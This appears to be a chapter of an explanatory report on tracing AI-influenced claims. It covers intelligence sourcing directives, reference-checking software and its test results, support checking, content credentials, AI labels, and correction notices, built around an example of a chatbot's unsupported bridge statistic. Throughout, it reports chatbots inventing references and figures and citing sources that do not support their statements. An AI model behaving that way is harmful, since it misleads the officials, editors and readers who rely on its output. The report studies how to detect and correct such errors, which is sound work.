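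The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, first issued Directive 206 in 2007. The current version, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), covers finished assessments that agencies send to outside readers. Analysts must add an endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a judgment depends on one. The endnote identifies who produced the information and helps readers retrieve it. It should refer to "the most original source" that has the information in a usable form, so an analyst who read about a study in a newspaper should normally find and cite the study.

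Works that only provide background go in a separate list, with an explanation of why each one is there. Analysts may not use this list just to show how much research they did. A separate list would have helped readers of Deloitte's welfare review, who couldn't tell which references the findings depended on.

The directive also guards against losing caveats. When analysts describe the quality of an intelligence source, such as its access or possible bias, they must take the description from the original report. If they change it substantially, they must say so and explain why.

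ODNI strongly encourages analysts to add a summary of all their sources, but does not require it. The summary should identify which sources are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting", so the analyst has to consider whether two reports share an origin. She may not be able to find out, because the endnote for a foreign service's report may identify only the country. Knowing the country could have shown analysts that the first two Niger reports came from the same service, but three services that unknowingly shared an informant would still look like three sources.

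Analysts must keep a copy of any source that might change or disappear, such as a web page, usually for at least a year. That may be too short, since Cureus took 16 months to retract its paper on bixonimania. In a crisis, an agency can send an assessment and add the sourcing up to 30 days later, but readers may have acted on the assessment by then. Agencies also remove all sourcing from the assessments they release to the public. This protects informants, but a reporter who quotes the public version has only the agency's authority to rely on.

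In December 2024, ODNI issued Standard 206-01, which applies these rules to public and commercial information. It replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research explains in a guide to the standard that analysts must now cite AI tools in enough detail for readers to judge what the tool contributed. When a data provider is not the original source, the citation should also identify who created the data, where it is hosted and any changes made to it. Another guide, *ICS 206–01*, lists what to record about an AI tool: its name, version, settings, performance and training data sources.

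Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot to summarise 12 bridge inspection reports. An invented citation with these details might look like this:

> ExampleChat 4.2, an AI tool, generated this summary on 3 March 2025 with default settings and web search off. The prompt was "Summarise the main defects in these reports." The input was 12 inspection reports, numbers 0411 to 0422. The tool missed 2 of 40 defects in an office test. Its training data is not disclosed. The conversation is saved as file 0311.

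If the official in the bridge example had filled in the same details for the 30 percent figure, the entry for input would have been "none". Ministry staff could then have seen that the chatbot had no data.

Reporters and trainers have welcomed the standard. Eliot Jardines, a former ODNI official, told Federal News Network that it made citing such sources much easier. According to MeriTalk, agencies should also limit sharing unevaluated open-source data under the standard. But no published audit seems to show how often analysts follow either rule, or whether doing so has made assessments more accurate. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit was still asking how to verify that AI summaries can be traced to their sources. The rules may also change, since the archived page of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*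 has a notice that the policies are under review.

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance with a watermark. Agencies can make exceptions for security. They must also keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable. However, free public AI tools that an agency uses lawfully and has not modified are exempt from nearly all of the directive, so the duty to tell recipients wouldn't cover an answer from an ordinary free chatbot, although the citation rules in Standard 206-01 still would.

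### Checking that references exist

Software can look up references much faster than a person can. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes how a free tool does it:

1. The user pastes in a reference or a whole list, and the software strips out formatting code.
2. It searches Crossref, a database of more than 140 million scholarly works, for up to three possible matches. If it finds none, it tries a second database, Semantic Scholar.
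3. It compares the title, authors, journal and year with the best match.
4. If the match scores below 70 out of 100, or any detail conflicts, it searches Semantic Scholar and a third database, OpenAlex, and compares the lists of authors.
5. It gives the user a confidence score, a list of suspicious details and a corrected reference.

To compare two titles, the software counts the fewest single-character changes that would turn one into the other, and divides by the length of the longer title:

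*similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer title)*

"Minor road bridges" and "minor rail bridges" are about different things, but they differ by only 3 changes in 16 letters, which makes them 81 percent similar. The tool therefore compares authors too. When the title matches well but the authors do not, it subtracts half a point for every percentage point missing from the author match. A reference with a 95 percent title match and none of the right authors would score 95 − 50 = 45, before further penalties.

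Badalova and Mayr tested this tool and four others on 71 genuine references and 33 problem references, some invented and others with wrong details. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows how much more likely each tool was to flag a problem reference than a genuine one.

| Tool | Problems caught, of 33 | Genuine references flagged, of 71 | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
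| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 1.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 |

In this test, a flag from any of the tools was weak evidence of a problem reference, and HalRef's flags were worthless. A pass could be much stronger evidence that a reference was genuine. RefChecker passed about half of the genuine references but only one of the 33 problem ones, so a genuine reference was about 16 times as likely to pass. These tools may therefore be more useful for confirming genuine references than for identifying problem ones. However, the test covered only three documents, and HalRef and HalluCiteChecker were built mainly for papers on language technology.

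Many false alarms arise before the software searches anything, because it has garbled the reference while reading it from a PDF. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 citations in surveys of AI research and classed 939 of them, or 17 percent, as "phantoms". But 737 of the phantoms were probably real papers with garbled text. Only 48, or 0.9 percent of all the citations, resembled nothing in the databases. İlter interpreted the 17 percent as a sign of decay in the literature, but later retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

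Several flagged references in a paper are better evidence of hallucination than one. In their study of language technology conferences, Sakai and colleagues found that every paper with nine or more flagged references contained hallucinated ones, while papers with only a few flags often had none. But most affected papers contained only a few hallucinated references, so requiring a high number of flags would miss many of them.

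The software costs little to run. *Phantom References* (Russinovich et al., 2026) reports a cost of about four cents per paper for one scan of a whole conference. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool that runs in seconds on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. Most of the work falls to the people who check the flagged references. If RefChecker flagged genuine references as often as it did in the test, an editor would have to look up about 25 of the 50 references in a paper whose references were all genuine, which would take 50 minutes at two minutes each.

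The editor also needs a standard for deciding whether a reference is hallucinated. *Testing Our Foundations* counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches found no such publication and the reference contained demonstrably false details. A reference with missing details did not count if the work could still be identified.

Newer systems use language models to handle untidy references. *CiteCheck* (2026) retrieves the likely publication and uses a model to check whether it matches the reference. *CiteAudit* (2026) divides the work among several AI agents and provides a common test for such tools. The test contains 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. Both systems check whether a work exists and whether the reference describes it correctly.

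Software that checks whether references exist would not catch an unsupported citation, because the cited work is real. Deloitte's citation of Terry Carney's article would have passed once somebody had corrected the title, even though the article was about something else. The software could make matters worse by suggesting corrections. If a chatbot invents a paper and the software suggests the nearest real one, a hurried author may accept it, which turns a fabricated reference into an unsupported citation.

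### Checking that a source supports a claim

Recent tools try to catch unsupported citations by finding the relevant passage in the cited work and asking a model whether the passage supports the citing sentence.

*Understanding before verifying* (2026) explains how the wording of a sentence can mislead software that checks its citation. Suppose an author writes, "Ageing bridges are a growing burden on our region, and a third of them have cracked bearings (Halden 2019)." Halden may have measured only the bearings. If the software searches for the whole sentence, it may retrieve a passage about regional budgets, or find support for only one half and approve the whole sentence. The paper's method first rewrites the sentence as the claim the source should support, then looks for evidence, and then gives a verdict.

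Chatbots' answers need to be checked against the sources they cite. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which 50 to 90 percent of answers from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support. The paper also describes evidence from inside one model that whether it cites a source is separate from whether it took the statement from that source.

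Models can still be useful for reading articles. In another study that the paper summarises, GPT-4 Turbo answered eight questions about scientific articles with 86 to 98 percent accuracy, judged against answers that people had checked. If a citation checker were 90 percent accurate on both sound and bad citations, it would wrongly reject about one in ten sound ones and approve about one in ten bad ones.

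A simple safeguard is to make the tool quote the passage it relied on, then search the source for those exact words. The literature review test used this check on every quotation. It exposes invented quotations with little effort, and a person can read the passage in a few seconds. The person still has to notice if the tool has quoted an opinion as a finding or left out a caveat in the next sentence.

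Support checking also covers only one link in the chain. The newspaper in the bridge example did print the 30 percent figure, so a perfect checker would approve the auditors' citation of it.

### Rules for authors, lawyers and contractors

Many authors do not check their references. Tay cites a survey in which 41.5 percent of 97 researchers copied reference entries without checking them. Journals and conferences are beginning to look for the resulting errors, but not consistently.

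At its 2026 meeting, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) checked the final versions of already accepted papers and found that more than 100 cited nonexistent works, according to Badalova and Mayr. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that the preprint server arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban for unchecked AI output such as invented references, and that the Lancet team wants journals to run automated checks before peer review. This would save reviewers' time and catch errors while the author still has to respond.

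Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends papers with worrying references back to their authors, and usually rejects them if the problem affects more than a small share of citations (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). PLOS said it was still "exploring options" for checking all its papers.

Courts mostly rely on fines and on lawyers' existing duty to check what they file. Some judges have added rules for AI. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the AI-written text. The regional federal appeals court decided against a similar rule in 2024. Certificates from lawyers would not have prevented the errors in the orders by Judges Neals and Wingate, because those errors came from the judges'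 own staff.

Government departments can put disclosure rules in their contracts. The US Department of Commerce's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR) Appendix* (2026) offers officials sample wording that ranges from disclosure to a complete ban. One clause requires bidders to disclose all AI tools they used to create their proposals. As worded, it covers the bid but not the report the winning bidder later delivers.

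A clause about the final report would also need to specify what the contractor must disclose. Deloitte's client knew that the firm was using AI to analyse computer code, but not that staff had asked chatbots to complete the citations. With a list of tools, the client still would not have known which footnotes to check. A more useful clause would require the contractor to keep a copy of the relevant page for every reference that supports a finding. A contractor can't produce a page from a book that doesn't exist, whether or not it admits to using AI. Keeping these copies takes little extra time if the writers have read their sources, and a department could check a random sample before paying.

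Disclosure rules work only if the person who used the AI reports it. The staff who ran the Copilot search for West Midlands Police did not initially tell their chief constable, so a rule requiring him to disclose AI use would have led him to falsely deny it. Disclosure rules can still make clear who is responsible if somebody hides AI use, but there is little evidence that they prevent errors.

### Signed files

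The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of technology and media companies, has a technical standard for recording a file's history in "content credentials", which are signed statements that accompany a photograph, video or document. The related Content Authenticity Initiative was founded to help people make better decisions about what to trust by giving them facts about how content was made.

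A camera, image generator or editing program records what it did, such as "created with an AI model". It then computes a checksum, a value that depends on the file's exact contents, and signs the record and the checksum with a secret digital key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to confirm who signed the file. Their software also recomputes the checksum, which will differ from the signed one if anyone has changed the contents without updating the credentials. When someone edits the file, software that supports the standard adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.

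This works for files, but claims often move without them. If the chatbot had signed its answer about the bridges, deleting "about" from the signed file would have changed the checksum. But the official typed the figure into a new memo, which the signature would not have covered. Many websites also strip credentials from uploaded files, and most older files never had any, so readers can infer very little from missing credentials.

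A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are true. If the ministry had signed its annual report, the signature would have been genuine but the 30 percent figure would still have had no basis. Signatures are more useful against impersonation. If Niger's government had routinely signed its contracts, the forged uranium documents would have been much easier to reject.

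### AI labels

With a label such as "Made with AI", readers can learn something about a text's origin without inspecting its history, but deciding which texts need a label is hard. A draft glossary from FADGI, a group of US federal agencies that works on digitisation, defines content as "AI-generated" if AI produced all or much of what is meaningful in it, and as "AI-modified" if AI changed an existing source. An official's memo with one figure from a chatbot fits neither definition well.

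HL7, an organisation that sets standards for health data, has drafted a format in which each AI-produced entry in a patient's record can carry details of the model, its input and its output (*StructureDefinition AI Provenance*, 2025). The format is at the earliest stage of development. If the record were sent to another hospital, a doctor there could see that a suggested diagnosis came from a model, but only if that hospital's system kept those details.

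Experiments on simple labels have had mixed results. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which labels made people doubt news headlines, even ones that were true or written by people. In another experiment, labels reduced belief in misleading AI-generated images. A third, on health information, found no significant overall effect.

Their own experiment tested an alternative they call provenance density, which shows readers how many of a text's claims have support. The 81 participants each read three short passages, about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some passages were accurate, while others contained invented details such as a "Hua Dynasty". One passage had no label, one had a banner saying it was AI-generated, and one had a panel showing, for example, "5/5 claims verified". Participants rated each passage from 0 (completely fabricated)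 to 10 (completely factual).

| What readers saw | Fabricated passages | Accurate passages |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| AI banner | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Provenance density panel | 3.9 | 8.1 |

Without a label, readers could not tell the accurate passages from the fabricated ones. The panel made a large difference, but the researchers had set it to show the correct answer every time. The experiment therefore shows that people use a reliable signal when they have one, but it does not test whether software can provide one. The topics also varied between conditions, and the panel appeared with a fabricated passage only when the topic was matcha.

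Zhang and colleagues found that accurate passages scored higher with the banner than without a label, so their results do not show that AI labels unfairly penalise accurate text, as they argue. The topics may explain the difference, but the evidence for a penalty comes from the earlier experiments.

The team separately tested software that calculates the score. For each claim, the software searches the web and gives each supporting site a weight *w*, which depends on the site's reputation and on how well its text matches the claim. It then combines the weights:

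*density = (1 − P) × tanh[ (1/5) × Σ (sum of w for each claim)<sup>1.2</sup> ]*

The function tanh makes the score level off at 1, and Σ adds up the results for all the claims. *P* is a penalty that rises when the model contradicts itself across five attempts at the same question.

On 200 answers, 41 of them hallucinated, this score ranked a good answer above a bad one about 54 percent of the time, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The inconsistency penalty alone reached 60 percent, and the web evidence alone reached 47 percent.

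The bridge figure shows how web evidence can fail when sources repeat one another. Suppose a chatbot consistently answers that 30 percent of the bridges are too old, and the software finds only the ministry's report, which gets the maximum weight of 1. The density is tanh(1/5), or 0.20. Once the newspaper and the auditors have repeated the figure, the software finds three reputable sites with a combined weight of 3, and the density rises to tanh(3<sup>1.2</sup>/5), or 0.63. The density has tripled although nobody has counted the bridges. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the software needs to check for duplicated evidence, but recognising that a newspaper relied on a ministry is harder than recognising copied text.

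### Tracing claims and correcting them

To trace a claim upstream, a reader follows each citation to the document behind it until they reach the evidence or a dead end. Only this practice directly tests whether the evidence exists, and it works whether the claim came from a chatbot or a person. Greenberg's study of muscle disease and the irrigation study both show that it can expose claims thousands of readers had accepted. The Sunday Times traced a claim with less effort when it asked the Dutch police about the Birmingham report.

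Tracing every claim would take far too long, so it makes sense to start with those that depend on a single citation and would change a decision if they were false.

The trail can end for innocent reasons. Analysts may have deleted a chat log, a company may refuse to explain its data, or an agency may have to protect an informant. One dead end doesn't prove that nobody has evidence, because other documents may cite a better source. But the person tracing the claim can stop presenting it as established and record where the trail ended, so the next reader doesn't repeat the work.

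If a claim turns out to be wrong, a correction has to reach the people who used it. At the time of the Lancet audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 percent of the papers with fabricated references, Retraction Watch reported. Publishers had therefore issued no notice to alert people who had cited those papers.

Even a published retraction notice may have little effect. In 2021, the information scientists Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction. Only 5.4 percent acknowledged the retraction. Some authors may have finished their papers before the notice appeared, but most had probably never seen it.

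A publisher can reach more people if it sends a correction or retraction notice to everyone who has cited the work, instead of waiting for them to visit its website. Citation databases already hold most of the links between journal articles that this requires. Reference managers can also help. Zotero warns users when a paper in their collection appears in Retraction Watch's database. Newspapers and ministries have no comparable index, so a ministry that corrects a figure would have to search for the articles that used it.

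When intelligence agencies withdrew Curveball's reports, they had no index of the assessments that relied on them. Directive 206 now requires an unambiguous identifier for each source, which should allow an agency to find those assessments when it withdraws a report. ODNI also lists a 2020 policy on revised and recalled intelligence products. Neither policy can remove a claim from a speech or a newspaper once an agency has released the claim without its sourcing.

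### Applying the practices to the bridge figure

The practices would have affected the chatbot's guess about the bridges at different points:

| Practice | Where it applies | Effect on the 30 percent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Citing the AI tool | The official's memo | Shows the ministry that the chatbot had no data |
| Keeping the evidence for each finding | The ministry's report | Stops the figure, because there is no evidence to keep |
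| Reference checker | The ministry's report | None, because "internal analysis" is not a published work |
| Support checker | The ministry's report | Restores the word "about" at most |
| Signed file | The ministry's report | Confirms only that the ministry issued it |
| AI label | The ministry's report | Probably none, because people wrote the report |
| Citing the most original source | The audit | Removes the newspaper as a second source, but leaves the figure |
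| Tracing upstream | The newspaper or the audit | Leads to the memo and then to the official |
| Correction notice | After someone finds the error | Limits further copying if it reaches the reporter and the auditors |

The memo was the earliest opportunity to break the chain. One line about the chatbot would have been enough, but only if the official had been willing to write it and the ministry's staff had read it. An official who is in a hurry, or embarrassed about using a chatbot, may leave that line out.

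The ministry could have stopped the figure without knowing that AI was involved. Before printing it, an editor could have sent one email asking for the "internal analysis" and would have received a memo with a number but no count of bridges. The editor could then have left the figure out or asked someone to check the inspection records, as the chatbot had recommended.

The reporter or the auditors could have asked the ministry the same question, but by then the ministry had published the figure under its own name and would have been more likely to refuse or answer vaguely. The auditors would also have had more to correct. Even if they left the number out of their own report, chatbots could still find it until the ministry corrected its report and the newspaper corrected its article.
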